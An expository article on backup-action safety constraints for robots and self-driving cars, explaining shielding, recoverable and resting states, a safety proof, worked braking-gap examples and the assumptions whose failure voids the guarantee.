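# Backup-action safety constraints: robots whose safety guarantee relies on people's emergency responses

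## What a safety guarantee is, and why it cannot cover every human action

A backup-action safety constraint is a rule for robots that move among people, especially self-driving cars. It forbids the robot from entering any situation in which a person's ordinary emergency response, such as braking, would no longer prevent an accident. This response is called the backup action. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021) proposed the rule in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, along with an algorithm that enforces it while the robot runs.

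Under such a rule, the robot's safety depends partly on what people do. The argument for accepting this apparent defect starts from the limits on what engineers can prove about a system that includes a person.

Researchers want proofs of safety because driving a robot and counting its accidents would take too long and could still give a misleading result. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) estimates the risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, and assumes that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Evidence for that rate would require about a billion hours on the road, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Even then, if a car averages one accident in N hours, a test of N hours has at least an e⁻² (about 13%)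 chance of showing none.

### Two cars in symbols

Inala and colleagues model a robot car and a car driven by a person. The *state* x consists of eight numbers: two position coordinates, a speed and a heading for each car. An *action* is a steering angle and an acceleration, both within fixed limits. Time runs in short steps, and the robot and the person take turns. The robot's action r changes the state x to an intermediate state x′, and the person's action h changes x′ to the next state. During a step of length τ, a car with speed v and heading θ moves v·cos θ·τ along one axis and v·sin θ·τ along the other, while the action changes its speed and heading. The *trajectory* is the infinite sequence x₀, x₀′, x₁, x₁′ and so on.

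The *safe set* contains the states in which the two cars are at least some fixed distance apart. A trajectory is safe if all its states are in the safe set.

The trajectory depends on both drivers and the designer controls only one, so a guarantee has to be that the trajectory is safe for every way the other driver might act within some set H, and from every starting state in some set X₀. The choice of H largely determines how hard the guarantee is to prove and how useful it is. If H contains only one predicted path, the proof is easy but of little use. If H contains everything a car can physically do, the guarantee covers every driver, including one who wants to crash.

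The starting states need some care too. Fraichard (2014), in *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?*, gives the example of a car that travels very fast towards a wall a few metres away. It has not hit anything, so its state still counts as safe, yet no braking or steering will save it. Fraichard's term for this is an inevitable collision state: whatever the robot does from there, a collision follows at some point. A robot that merely checks whether it is touching something now will therefore find out too late. It has to stay away from the states that lead unavoidably to contact, and to do that it must reason about the future. (The reasoning is all that such a guarantee covers. Brake failures, software bugs and misread sensors can cause accidents in a robot whose every decision was correct.)

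### The person as an opponent

If H contains every action the other car can physically take, engineers are treating its driver as an opponent who may steer into the robot on purpose. The encounter is then a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Engineers can use this worst-case model without believing that drivers behave this way, because a robot that can escape such an opponent can escape any driver.

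Intent Robotics Lab's *Safety & Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction*, a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, builds the game from four ingredients: the possible states, the physics, the actions open to the opponent, and the failure set, here the states in which the cars collide. Together they determine a value for every state:

V(x) is the largest minimum gap between the cars that the robot can guarantee over all later times, whatever strategy the person uses.

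Starting from state x, V(x) is the smallest gap that will occur between the cars if the robot tries to keep the gap as large as possible and the person tries to make it as small as possible. The gap counts as negative when the cars overlap. If V(x) is positive, the robot has a strategy that avoids a collision whatever the person does. If V(x) is zero or less, the person can force a collision.

Engineers compute V backwards in time, using a method called backward reachability. They start from the collisions and add any slightly earlier state from which the person could drive in a way that leads to a collision whatever the robot does. They repeat this step, adding states further and further from contact, until the unsafe region stops growing. The growth stops if the person's car is no faster or more powerful than the robot; otherwise the person can always catch up eventually. Backward reachability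 accounts for the robot's reactions, such as swerving when the person swerves. A forward calculation leaves out these reactions and keeps the robot away from every place the person could reach, so the region it rules out grows with every second of prediction.

Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, carried out this calculation for two cars. A cautious driver would recognise the unsafe states. A robot travelling faster than the person's car should not be close behind it, because the person may brake abruptly, and a slower robot should not be close in front. When the cars run side by side, the unsafe region is pear-shaped, because a car can swing its front out of the way more quickly than its rear. The calculation covered about ten million grid points and took about 70 hours,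 but it is done in advance, so on the road the robot only looks up the stored values, a hundred times a second.

The robot's permitted actions follow from V. While V is comfortably positive, the robot may do as it likes. Once V falls to a small margin, the controller admits only those actions r for which

∇V(x) · ẋ ≥ 0 for every action h that the person might take,

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes under r and h, and ∇V is the slope of V. In words, V must not fall even under the person's worst reply. Often several actions pass, and the robot can take the one closest to its original plan.

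Leung and colleagues tested the method on a full-scale experimental robot car. In the test, two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a limited distance, as cars do where drivers merge onto and off a highway. This is called traffic weaving. The average speed was about 8 metres per second. For safety, the other car was either virtual, with a person at a joystick, or a radio-controlled model at one-tenth scale. The robot had to track the model with its own laser sensors, and these trials ran at about 4 metres per second. The people deliberately drove carelessly and swerved blindly towards the robot.

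The robot car avoided collisions while driving fairly smoothly. A controller that switched to the most extreme escape maneuver whenever V was low sent the car well outside its lane. A gentler controller, which only excluded actions that lowered V, was nearly as safe and almost as smooth as a controller that ignored the danger. In a simulated comparison, a robot that assumed the other car would hold its speed and heading hit that car when its driver curved across the lane.

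V still dipped below zero in every case, in both the hardware trials and the simulations, although in theory it never should. Leung and colleagues attribute this to their model of the robot, which let it set any steering angle at once, whereas the real car needs about two seconds to turn its wheels from one extreme to the other. V could drop from 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second, which can be read as 30 centimetres of overlap had the person really been trying to crash. A wider margin would not have helped, because V is roughly 0.5 at the side-by-side start, and a robot that treated 0.5 as too dangerous could not have swapped lanes at all.

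These are good results for the worst-case model. They concern one other car, though, and mostly a road with room to swerve.

### Why no robot is safe against everyone

Nobody can guarantee safety regardless of what others do. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which describes the chip maker NVIDIA's collision-avoidance method, shows this with a robot car in a single lane between two other cars. If the car in front brakes and the car behind accelerates, the space between them shrinks at a rate that those two alone determine. Once that space is shorter than the robot car, there is a collision, and the robot can influence only whether it is hit at the front or the rear. The same can happen on a wider road if cars in the neighbouring lanes block the way out to the side.

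A robot car could avoid ever being boxed in by other cars only by staying parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time, point out that cars get boxed in on every highway with more than two lanes.

Stopping does not help either, since another car can hit a stationary one. Some roboticists have therefore settled for a weaker guarantee called passive safety. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) defines it as allowing collisions only when a moving obstacle runs into the robot while the robot is standing still. *Motion Safety with People* (Fraichard, 2015) defends such weaker guarantees with the motto "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing", and adds that if every moving thing kept to passive safety, there would be no collisions at all. But even passive safety is too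 strict for a busy road. Nistér and colleagues note that a car that must be at rest before anything can touch it could not drive at speed on a congested highway, where other cars might close in from all sides.

The impossibility of covering every human action matters even when nobody behaves badly, because a robot that tries to do so makes less progress. Suppose a robot follows another car at 30 metres per second, needs half a second to react and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It travels 15 metres before its brakes act and another 75 while stopping. If it can assume that the leader brakes no harder than it does, a gap of 15 metres is enough, because the leader also travels 75 metres while stopping. If the leader might stop dead, the gap has to be 90 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that a car which allows for unlimited braking must treat every vehicle ahead as if it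 were already standing still, and normal traffic cannot flow that way. In a merging example from the Intent Robotics Lab lecture, a robot that plans for the worst case gives up and swerves away even when the person yields.

The problem is worse with pedestrians. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within 15 metres of their starting point after ten seconds. As Fraichard describes, the region that people might occupy grows until it covers the whole environment. Every state of the robot then counts as an inevitable collision state, and a planner that requires proof of safety finds no plan.

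The result is a frozen robot, which stands still or dodges about needlessly although a way through exists. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that uncertainty about people is only part of the cause. Even if the robot could predict exactly where each person would walk in its absence, two people coming towards it shoulder to shoulder would still appear to block the path. The robot would go the long way round, although they would in fact step apart to let it pass. Trautman tested navigation methods in 488 runs in a university dining hall at peak hours. A planner that left out this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that included it. The best planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control, in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. In one run, a robot whose planner did not account for people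 making room hit a wall while getting out of their way. Excessive caution can therefore be unsafe as well as slow, and the remedy in these runs was to assume that people would make room.

### Predicting the person instead

The other common approach is to learn from recordings how people actually move, and plan around that. Hardly anyone swerves into a car on purpose, so a robot that ignores such swerves gains a lot of room to maneuver at little apparent risk. If the learned model included every action that people take, a robot that was safe against the model would also be safe against people. Leung and colleagues themselves used a predictive model of the other driver to choose the robot's path through the lane swap, and kept the worst-case calculation in a lower layer that stepped in when the prediction failed.

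A learned model of human behavior cannot easily supply the guarantee. Inala and colleagues argue that different people behave differently, that people in a laboratory may not behave like people on a street, and that nobody can collect data from every setting. Even the best models make errors, and the robot may be unprepared for an action its model failed to predict. If the model predicts a single future, the proof no longer holds once the person does something else, as happened with the simulated robot whose plan relied on the other car holding its course. If the model gives probabilities, the robot can keep the risk of a collision low but cannot prove that none will happen.

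A further difficulty is that people respond to the robot. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) uses the term *prediction-then-planning* for methods that forecast people's movements and then plan around the forecast, assuming that the robot's actions will not change those movements. That assumption leads back to the frozen robot. People's responses also undermine testing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a traffic simulator that reproduces how people react to current driving software may be wrong about a later version, if that version occasionally does something odd that confuses nearby drivers. The same applies to any learned model of drivers, because its data come from encounters with an earlier robot or with no robot at all.

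More data and better models will narrow these gaps, and a designer can also use predictions to make the worst case less extreme rather than to replace it. But any guarantee that lets the robot move will still depend on some assumption about people, whether the designer states it or leaves it implicit in a training set. A stated assumption can be weak. For example, a designer can assume that drivers will brake rather than crash without knowing where they are going or how patient they are. Inala and colleagues want to make as few assumptions as possible while still allowing for everything a responsible person might do.

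## The constraint: keep the person's emergency action sufficient

The assumption that drivers will brake rather than crash is too vague for a proof because it doesn't specify how hard they brake, when they start, or what they expect the robot to do in the meantime. Inala and colleagues specify these details in a model of the person, and count a robot as safe if it avoids collisions with everyone who fits the model.

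### A model of the person

At each turn, the person in this model compares plans. A plan is an endless list of actions h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, one for each time step. The person does not know what the robot will do, but has in mind a set A of robot actions and allows for any of them at any step. These are the *anticipated robot actions*. The person scores each plan by how well it would turn out in the worst case:

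J(h₀, h₁, …) = the minimum of ρ₀ + γρ₁ + γ²ρ₂ + … over all sequences of robot actions from A.

Here ρₜ is the person's reward for step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The person picks a plan with the highest score, carries out its first action, and plans again at the next turn. This is a *maximin* choice, because it maximises a minimum.

The rewards can reflect almost anything, such as hurry, comfort or a dislike of waiting behind robots. Inala and colleagues require only that ρₜ be −∞ whenever the state before or after the person's action lies outside the safe set, which for two cars means that they are too close together. A single −∞ makes the whole sum −∞, however far in the future the collision lies. A plan that could end in a collision under some anticipated robot behavior therefore scores −∞, however much time it saves, and the person prefers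 any plan that could not. The likelihood of the collision makes no difference, because the model contains no probabilities.

Nobody drives quite like this, but for the guarantee it is enough that people choose some plan that scores above −∞ whenever one exists. The plan doesn't have to be the best one, so they may drive inefficiently or change their minds at every step.

Even this is an idealisation, since real drivers do crash. Inala, Ma and colleagues offer two explanations in *Safe Human-Interactive Control Modulo Fault*, an earlier draft of the same work. A driver may have had a safe plan and failed to follow it, perhaps because they did not see the other car, or the other car may have done something unexpected, such as cutting in. The model excludes drivers who fail to look but not unexpected actions by the other car, so the robot has to make sure that anything unexpected it does is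 harmless.

A plan in this model is a fixed list of actions, so the person cannot react to what the robot does. Suppose an oncoming robot might swerve left or right. A person who waits to see which way it goes, and then dodges the other way, may be safe. But no fixed list of actions is safe against both swerves, so in this model the person has no safe plan. In the worst-case model, by contrast, the value V accounts for reactions by both sides.

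### The backup actions

The robot does not know the person's rewards, the actions they are considering, or the set A. Inala and colleagues think it is implausible that anyone could know these exactly, so they ask the designer for only one action for the robot and one set of actions for the person.

The *robot's backup action*, r*, is the emergency action that the robot falls back on. The assumption about it is that

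r* is in A.

The person always allows for the possibility that the robot will take this action. Typically, the robot brakes gently to a stop without changing direction, but the action can also depend on the situation. On a highway, where stopping in a lane is dangerous, the robot might pull over to the shoulder first. At an intersection, it might drive to the far side before braking so that it doesn't block the crossing.

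The *person's backup set*, B, is a range of emergency actions. The assumption about it is a conditional:

if J(h₀, h₁, …) = −∞ for every plan, then the person's next action is in B.

For a driver behind the robot, Inala and colleagues let B contain every action that brakes at or above some minimum rate. The designer need not know how hard a particular driver will brake, and the driver may brake differently from one step to the next.

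The "if" greatly weakens the assumption, because the person has to choose from B only when they have no plan left that is safe against everything they anticipate. Until then, they may speed up, change lanes or drive close behind the robot, provided that the action starts a safe plan. The robot therefore cannot count on a driver to brake merely because braking would be polite or would make the robot's task easier.

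Without this conditional, a maximin model would give the person no reason to brake rather than accelerate once every plan scores −∞, because all plans would tie. The later assumption determines what the person does in such a tie. In the earlier draft, Inala and colleagues assumed only that B contains at least one action that the person considers, which leaves the person's choice in a tie open.

In the model, a person who starts with a safe plan will always have one until the robot takes an action outside A, the set of actions the person anticipates. The plan is safe against every sequence of anticipated robot actions. If the person carries out its first step and the robot does something anticipated, the rest of the plan is therefore still safe. The backup set is for the moments after the robot does something unanticipated.

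### Which mistakes are cautious

A designer will inevitably get A and B somewhat wrong, so it matters which errors are harmless.

Making the backup set B too large is safer than making it too small. If B contains only braking at 3 m/s² or harder, the guarantee does not apply to a driver who brakes at 2 m/s² in an emergency. If the designer extends B to include braking at 2 m/s², the guarantee covers this driver and everyone it covered before. However, the robot then has to be safe against more actions, so it must keep longer gaps and will pass up more opportunities to merge or turn.

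Assuming that people anticipate too few robot actions is safer than assuming they anticipate too many. Suppose a designer believes that drivers are always ready for the robot to brake as hard as it can, and so makes full braking the backup action r*. If drivers are ready only for gentle braking, r* is not in the set A of anticipated actions, and the robot may stop too abruptly for them to respond. If the designer instead assumes only that drivers are ready for a gentle stop, and uses that as the backup action, the guarantee holds for drivers who anticipate nothing else as well as for those who anticipate many other actions. Inala and colleagues therefore ask for only one member of A.

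### Resting and recoverable states

Write f(x, r, h) for the state that follows x after the robot has done r and the person has done h. A *resting state* is a state x for which

x is in the safe set, and f(x, r*, h) = x for every h in B.

A resting state is a safe state that does not change while both sides use their backup actions. For example, two cars stopped far enough apart are in a resting state if their backup actions are to brake. The cars in the earlier draft cannot reverse, so braking leaves a stopped car where it is, and steering does not change its heading. Inala and colleagues assume that every encounter starts in a resting state.

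This definition limits how cautious a designer can be about B. If B included pressing the accelerator, a stopped car could drive off, so no state with a stopped car would be a resting state. If B included every physically possible action, there would be no resting states at all, and the constraint would be useless. The backup set must therefore consist of actions that end the encounter.

A *recoverable state* is one from which the backup actions always lead safely to rest. More exactly, suppose that the robot has just acted and it is the person's turn. The state x′ is recoverable within k steps if, for every sequence of person's actions h₀, h₁, … from B, with the robot doing r* at each of its turns,

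- every state up to step k is in the safe set, and
- the state at step k is a resting state.

The number k must be large enough for both cars to stop. A car braking at 3 m/s² from 20 m/s needs 6.7 seconds, or 67 steps of a tenth of a second. The definition covers the whole future even though k is finite, because nothing changes after both cars stop.

The person may do anything in B, in any order, and the robot has to be safe in every case using only one response, r*. If the robot could escape by swerving but not by doing r*, the state does not count as recoverable, though the worst-case model would let the robot swerve. Inala and colleagues fix the robot's response in advance, which rules out some escapable states but avoids having to solve a game between the two drivers. It is enough to work out where the drivers could end up while both use their backup actions.

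In state x, the robot may take an action r only if the resulting state x′ is recoverable. Otherwise it must take r*. For example, a robot about to merge in front of a person must check whether the two could still stop safely just after its next action, with the person braking as weakly as B allows.

### Safe modulo fault

Recoverability is a property of a single state. The guarantee that a designer wants concerns the robot's behavior over whole encounters, and Inala and colleagues call it being *safe modulo fault*. Let a policy be a rule that assigns an action to every state. A robot's policy is safe modulo fault for a set of starting states X₀ if

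for every x₀ in X₀, and for every policy of the person that meets the assumptions, all the states x₀, x₀′, x₁, x₁′, … are in the safe set.

Three assumptions determine H, the set of ways the other driver might act: the driver counts a collision as −∞ and chooses accordingly, anticipates r*, and acts from B when they have no safe plan. H is far larger than a single predicted path because it covers drivers with any destination, any degree of impatience and any expectations about the robot beyond r*. It doesn't include everything a car can physically do, since it leaves out drivers who crash on purpose or fail to brake in an emergency.

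In mathematics, "modulo" means "setting aside". A robot that is safe modulo fault is safe with every person who meets the assumptions, but the definition doesn't cover encounters with anyone else. Despite the word "fault", it also doesn't determine who is to blame for an accident. Inala and colleagues prove that a robot that keeps to the constraint is safe modulo fault.

### One car behind another

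In the simplest case, a person's car follows a robot in the same lane, and both travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The backup set B contains braking at 3 m/s² or harder, and the robot's backup action is to brake at 4 m/s².

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The robot therefore needs 400/8 = 50 metres, and the person, if they brake no harder than B requires, needs 400/6 = 66.7 metres. The robot brakes harder, so it is always the slower of the two, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. For the state to be recoverable, the gap at the start must be at least 66.7 − 50 = 16.7 metres, plus whatever minimum distance the safe set prescribes.

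That calculation has the person braking at the same moment as the robot. If they take a second to respond, they travel another 20 metres first, and the gap has to be 36.7 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a general formula for such gaps. If the follower holds a steady speed during the response delay, it reduces to

gap = v·(delay) + v²/2b_person − v²/2b_robot,

provided that the robot brakes at least as hard as the person.

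Now suppose the robot's backup action is to brake at 8 m/s², close to the limit for an ordinary car on a dry road. The robot stops in 25 metres, and the person still needs 66.7. The gap has to be 41.7 metres if the person responds at once and 61.7 metres if they take a second to respond. When the response is immediate, the robot's harder braking more than doubles the gap it needs behind it.

| Robot's backup braking | Gap behind, immediate response | Gap behind, 1 s delay | Clear road the robot needs ahead |
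|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 0 m | 3 m | 100 m |
| 3 m/s² | 0 m | 20 m | 66.7 m |
| 4 m/s² | 16.7 m | 36.7 m | 50 m |
| 8 m/s² | 41.7 m | 61.7 m | 25 m |

(In the top row the formula does not apply, because the robot brakes more gently than the person. With a delay, the gap shrinks by 3 metres before the person has slowed to the robot's speed, and then grows again.)

The last column is the distance the robot needs to stop in front of a stationary obstacle. When the robot brakes at 3 m/s² or more, the space in front and the space behind add up to the distance the person needs to stop, which is 66.7 metres with an immediate response and 86.7 metres with the delay. Braking harder therefore reduces the space needed in front but increases the space needed behind by the same amount.

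The robot's own braking rate is therefore part of the constraint. If the robot checked its gaps assuming that it would brake at 4 m/s², it must then brake at that rate, even if its brakes can deliver more. Suppose the robot brakes at 8 m/s² instead, with a person 16.7 metres behind it. The robot stops after 25 metres, and the person runs into it at about 12 metres per second, even though they braked at 3 m/s² from the same moment, as the designer assumed.

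Braking rates of 3 and 4 m/s² are realistic. Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, an automated car making an ordinary lane change may not make an approaching driver brake harder than 3 m/s², and in a fallback stop the car itself should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

The backup set affects the figures just as strongly. If the designer wants to cover people who brake at only 2 m/s², the person's stopping distance becomes 100 metres. A robot that brakes at 4 m/s² then needs a gap of 50 metres instead of 16.7, even if the person responds immediately. If B contained every action, as in the worst-case model, no gap would be enough, because a follower who keeps driving will eventually hit a stopped robot.

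When the robot is behind the person, the opposite end of B matters, because the danger is now that the person stops too quickly. If their car can brake at up to 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres, and a robot that brakes at 4 m/s² has to stay 25 metres back. A gentler backup action therefore makes the robot easier to follow but requires it to leave a larger gap to the car ahead.

### Two drivers behind the robot

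An example with the same numbers shows how the conditional works. The robot again drives at 20 metres per second, its backup action is braking at 4 m/s², and both of the following drivers have cars that can brake at 8 m/s².

A tailgater follows the robot 5 metres behind at the same speed, expecting that it might brake at up to 4 m/s² at any moment. Their safe plan is to brake at 8 m/s², which would stop them in 25 metres while the robot took 50. Braking at 3 m/s² would require a gap of 16.7 metres to avoid a collision. Because they have a safe plan, the assumptions let them stay where they are. If the robot brakes, the guarantee depends on the tailgater braking as hard as that plan requires, regardless of the minimum rate in B.

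The robot makes a lane change that a nervous driver had not anticipated and ends up 20 metres in front of them at the same speed. The driver fears that it may stop dead, perhaps because it hits something. Even at full braking they would need 25 metres to stop, so no plan is safe against everything they anticipate. The model then requires an action from B, so they brake at 3 m/s² or harder. This is sufficient because the robot will in fact brake at no more than 4 m/s², and 16.7 metres are enough for that.

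The tailgater does not have to use B, but the driver with four times as much room does, because the two expect different things from the robot. The backup set matters most for people who anticipate more than the robot will actually do, because they are the ones who can run out of safe plans while the state is still recoverable.

### Adding the response delay

Inala and colleagues mention that a person needs a reasonable amount of time to brake. But they assume that a person without a safe plan takes an action from the backup set B at their very next turn. With steps of a tenth of a second, a driver would have to respond almost instantly. The nervous driver above would have to react that fast too. If they took a second to start braking, 20 metres would not be enough, and the robot should not have changed lanes.

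Inala and colleagues allow the sets to vary over time, so the definition can account for the delay. The designer can replace the single set B with B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on, one for each step after the danger begins. For a delay of one second and steps of a tenth of a second, the first ten sets would contain what a driver might do before responding, and only the later ones would require braking at 3 m/s² or harder. The robot then has to track the time since the danger began, and k has to increase by ten steps.

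The designer must also decide what to include in the early sets. If they contain only driving at a steady speed, the gap for a robot that brakes at 4 m/s² is the 36.7 metres from the table. But a driver who has not noticed the danger may be speeding up, and the formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allows for this. If the person accelerates at 2 m/s² for the whole second, they travel 21 metres and reach 22 m/s. They then need another 80.7 metres to stop, so the gap must be 51.7 metres.

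## What is proved, and what each assumption contributes

Inala and colleagues prove their theorem for a robot with a *shield*, a run-time check that enforces the constraint by replacing any action of the robot's ordinary controller that would not lead to a recoverable state with r*. The theorem is:

If x₀ is a resting state and the person meets the assumptions, then x₀, x₀′, x₁, x₁′, … are all in the safe set.

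The sequence never ends, so the guarantee has no time limit, even though the shield checks only k steps ahead. The guarantee also holds for any ordinary controller, including a neural network or a crude program that ignores other cars.

### The invariant

The proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true at every step. It concerns the states x′ₜ, in which the robot has just acted and it is the person's turn:

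either the person has a safe plan (one with J > −∞), or x′ₜ is recoverable.

Without a person, one of the two conditions would be enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) describes an earlier shield of this kind, which uses the ordinary controller only if the next state is recoverable, so a robot on its own never leaves the recoverable states. *SHARP* (2021) needs only one condition even when a person is present, because its shield keeps the state inside a set that the robot can defend against the worst human action.

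The backup-action constraint cannot work like this, because people who have a safe plan may do as they like, which can take them out of the recoverable states. For example, the tailgater 5 metres behind the robot is too close for the state to be recoverable, but is ready to brake hard enough.

Each half of the invariant ensures that x′ₜ itself is safe. The reward ρ₀ is −∞ if the state before the person's action is unsafe, so nobody can have a safe plan in an unsafe state. A recoverable state is safe by definition.

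### The proof

At the start, both cars are at rest. If the ordinary controller acts, x₀′ is recoverable because the shield requires it. If the robot takes r* instead, it stays at rest, and any action from the person's backup set B keeps the person's car at rest too, so x₀′ is again recoverable.

Now suppose that the invariant holds in x′ₜ. The person acts, leading to xₜ₊₁, and then the robot acts, leading to x′ₜ₊₁. The proof must show that xₜ₊₁ is safe and that the invariant holds in x′ₜ₊₁.

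If the robot's action comes from its ordinary controller, the invariant holds in x′ₜ₊₁ because the shield has already checked that this state is recoverable. This is true however much the action surprises the person. The rest of the proof covers the person's action and the robot's backup action.

*The person has a safe plan.* They choose some plan h₀, h₁, h₂, … with J > −∞ and carry out h₀. The first reward ρ₀ cannot be −∞, so xₜ₊₁ is safe. Suppose the robot now takes r*. The person anticipated r*, so their plan is safe against every sequence of anticipated actions that begins with it. For each of these sequences,

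ρ₀ + γ(ρ₁ + γρ₂ + …) ≥ J(h₀, h₁, …) > −∞.

The bracket is the total reward from the rest of the plan, h₁, h₂, …, starting in the new state. This total is at least (J − ρ₀)/γ, which is finite, whatever anticipated actions the robot takes later. The rest of the plan is therefore still safe, and the invariant holds. The person may switch to another safe plan at the next turn, since the proof requires only that a safe plan exists.

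With the tailgater 5 metres behind, the robot has no ordinary action that leads to a recoverable state, so it has to brake. In the model this is safe despite the short gap, because the robot brakes at 4 m/s² and the tailgater has allowed for exactly that.

If the person has no safe plan, the invariant guarantees that x′ₜ is recoverable, and by assumption the person takes an action from B. Recoverability covers every sequence of actions from B, so xₜ₊₁ is safe. If the robot then takes r*, the two have completed one step of a sequence that leads to a resting state after k steps. They reach that state after k − 1 more steps and stay there for the next one, because resting states do not change. So x′ₜ₊₁ is also recoverable within k steps.

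This step fails under the weaker assumption in the earlier draft by Inala and colleagues, which lets people accelerate when they have no safe plan.

By induction, the invariant holds at every turn, and every state is safe. The robot may surprise people only by entering a recoverable state. Otherwise, it takes the one action they are sure to have allowed for.

The proof also relies on recoverability covering every state on the way to rest, not only the final one. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) found that the following-distance formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can miss a collision that happens before the cars stop, because it compares their stopping places. Suppose a person driving at 25 metres per second is 5 metres behind a robot doing 15, and the person brakes at 8 m/s² while the robot brakes at 2 m/s². The person's car hits the robot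 after 0.6 seconds, because it would need 8.3 metres of space to slow to the robot's speed. The formula misses this because the car's calculated stopping place is 22 metres behind the robot's.

### Removing one assumption at a time

Each of the following counterexamples breaks one assumption and keeps the others. Unless stated otherwise, the person drives behind the robot, both cars travel at 20 m/s, r* is braking at 4 m/s², and B contains braking at 3 m/s² or harder.

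**The person does not put safety first.** A robot is stopped in front of a driver who would rather scrape the robot's bumper than wait. The driver has a safe plan, which is to stay put, but moves forward and hits the robot. The robot is already doing everything r* requires.

A large but finite penalty for collisions would not fix this. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points and each 0.1-second step multiplies later rewards by γ = 0.9. A collision 6.7 seconds away then counts for 1,000 × 0.9⁶⁷, or about 0.9 points, so a driver will press on if doing so gains one point now.

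**The person does not expect the robot to brake.** A driver 5 metres behind the robot always assumes that it will hold its current speed. The state is not recoverable, so the robot has to brake. The driver still expects to be safe if they carry on and brake a little later, so the model does not require them to brake yet. After 1.3 seconds the gap is 1.7 metres and they are closing at 5.2 m/s. Even braking at 8 m/s² is now too late, because the robot is still slowing down. This happens even though the driver wants to avoid a collision above all else and would have used B as soon as they had no safe plan left.

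**The person brakes more gently than B allows.** The gap is 16.7 metres, so the state is just recoverable, but the car behind has worn brakes that can slow it at only 2 m/s². The driver expects the robot to brake and has no plan that would avoid a collision, so they brake as hard as they can. They hit the robot after about four seconds, at a relative speed of 8 m/s. A driver with good brakes who responds late breaks the same assumption, because their first few actions are not in B.

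Suppose someone switches on the controller when the robot is already moving at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a broken-down car, and the robot needs 50 metres to stop. Each step of the induction would be valid, but the invariant is false at the start.

Inala and colleagues assume more than the proof needs. The induction works from any starting state in which r* leads to a recoverable state, even if the cars are already moving. This matters on a highway, where cars usually meet at speed. The robot must then notice the other car early enough. At 30 metres per second, with braking at 4 m/s², it needs 112.5 metres to stop, so it must detect a stationary car from further away than that.

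This kind of restriction is common. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin surveyed 104 papers on software-controlled machines in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) and found that many of their safety guarantees hold only from particular starting states. They warn that users may take such a guarantee to hold everywhere.

**The model of the cars is wrong.** On a 10% downhill slope, gravity reduces a car's braking by about 1 m/s². A driver who presses the pedal hard enough to brake at 3 m/s² on a flat road brakes at only 2 m/s² on the slope, while a robot that regulates its own deceleration still brakes at 4 m/s². They collide, as they did with the worn brakes.

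Koopman and colleagues list many other causes of weak braking, such as overheated or wet brakes, cold or worn tyres, and bends, where turning uses some of the tyres' grip. If the robot is behind, the danger is that the person brakes too hard, which better tyres or even a stronger leg can cause. The hardest situations are those where conditions change during braking, such as when the robot stops on dry tarmac while the car behind is still on ice. Steering can cause similar problems. When Leung and colleagues tested a robot car, its wheels turned more slowly than in their model.

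**The sensors are wrong.** If the robot measures the speed of the car behind as 18 metres per second instead of 20, it will calculate a stopping distance of 54 metres instead of 66.7 and accept a gap of 4 metres where it needs 16.7. Safety margins help with errors of a known size. But Koopman and colleagues point out that a run of wildly wrong measurements is always possible, and that a car may not have time to take enough readings to make the probability negligible.

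Li and colleagues found that papers seldom state such conditions. Of the assumptions they catalogued, 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, and even fewer concerned human behavior, presumably in part because they excluded research on human interaction.

**The person becomes more fearful.** The proof also assumes that A, the set of robot actions that the person anticipates, does not grow unexpectedly. In the earlier example of the tailgater 5 metres behind, the robot starts to brake and the tailgater begins to fear that it might stop dead. Like the nervous driver, they now have no safe plan, and under the model they need only take some action from B. If they brake at 3 m/s², they hit the robot after about three seconds.

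A frightened driver would probably brake much harder, but the assumptions don't require it. Letting A vary over time solves the problem only if the person's plans already allow for the variation. It doesn't help if the person's expectations change in a way they didn't foresee, which seems quite likely after a robot does something odd.

### A conditional guarantee is not a collision probability

What follows from the theorem is an "if … then" statement. Li and colleagues write the general form of such a guarantee as

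(proof in the model) and (assumptions true in reality) ⇒ (guarantee true in reality).

If a person meets the assumptions and the model of the cars is accurate, there will be no collision. This is stronger than concluding that the risk is low, because it allows no exceptions. But it is not an estimate of how often collisions will happen on the road.

To see what is missing, let F be the event that at least one assumption fails during an encounter. The theorem rules out collisions without F, so

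P(collision) = P(F) × P(collision, given F) ≤ P(F).

The proof doesn't determine either factor on the right. P(F) depends on drivers, brakes, sensors and weather, and experiments are needed to measure how well people meet the assumptions. If the assumptions fail in one encounter in a thousand, and one failure in fifty leads to a collision, there will be one collision in 50,000 encounters. The theorem would still hold if that rate were a hundred times higher or lower.

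The second factor also depends on the robot. One robot might always merge 100 metres in front of people, while another always leaves exactly 16.7 metres. Both are safe modulo fault. But if the driver behind has worn brakes and can manage only 2 m/s², the first robot can stop without being hit and the second cannot. Two robots covered by the same theorem, with the same B, can therefore have very different accident rates. If a designer uses the whole margin in every encounter, each failure of the assumptions becomes much more dangerous.

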